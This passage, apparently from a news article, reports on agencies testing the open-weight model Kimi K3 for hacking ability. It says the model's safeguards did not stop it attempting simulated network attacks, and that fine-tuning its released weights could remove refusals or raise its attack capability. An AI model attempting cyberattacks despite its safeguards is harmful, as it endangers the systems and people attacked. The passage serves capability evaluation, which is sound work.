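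The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so removing its refusals might not have changed these results much. But further training in hacking could have raised them.

The agencies ran only a selection of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model, and they reported no tests with image input. They left out identifying people, working out where photographs were taken, and helping with laboratory work. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot AI has since released the weights, and the company's licence permits fine-tuning, subject to its terms. Either agency can now download the model and run the missing tests on it, or on a fine-tuned version, without depending on Moonshot AI's service.
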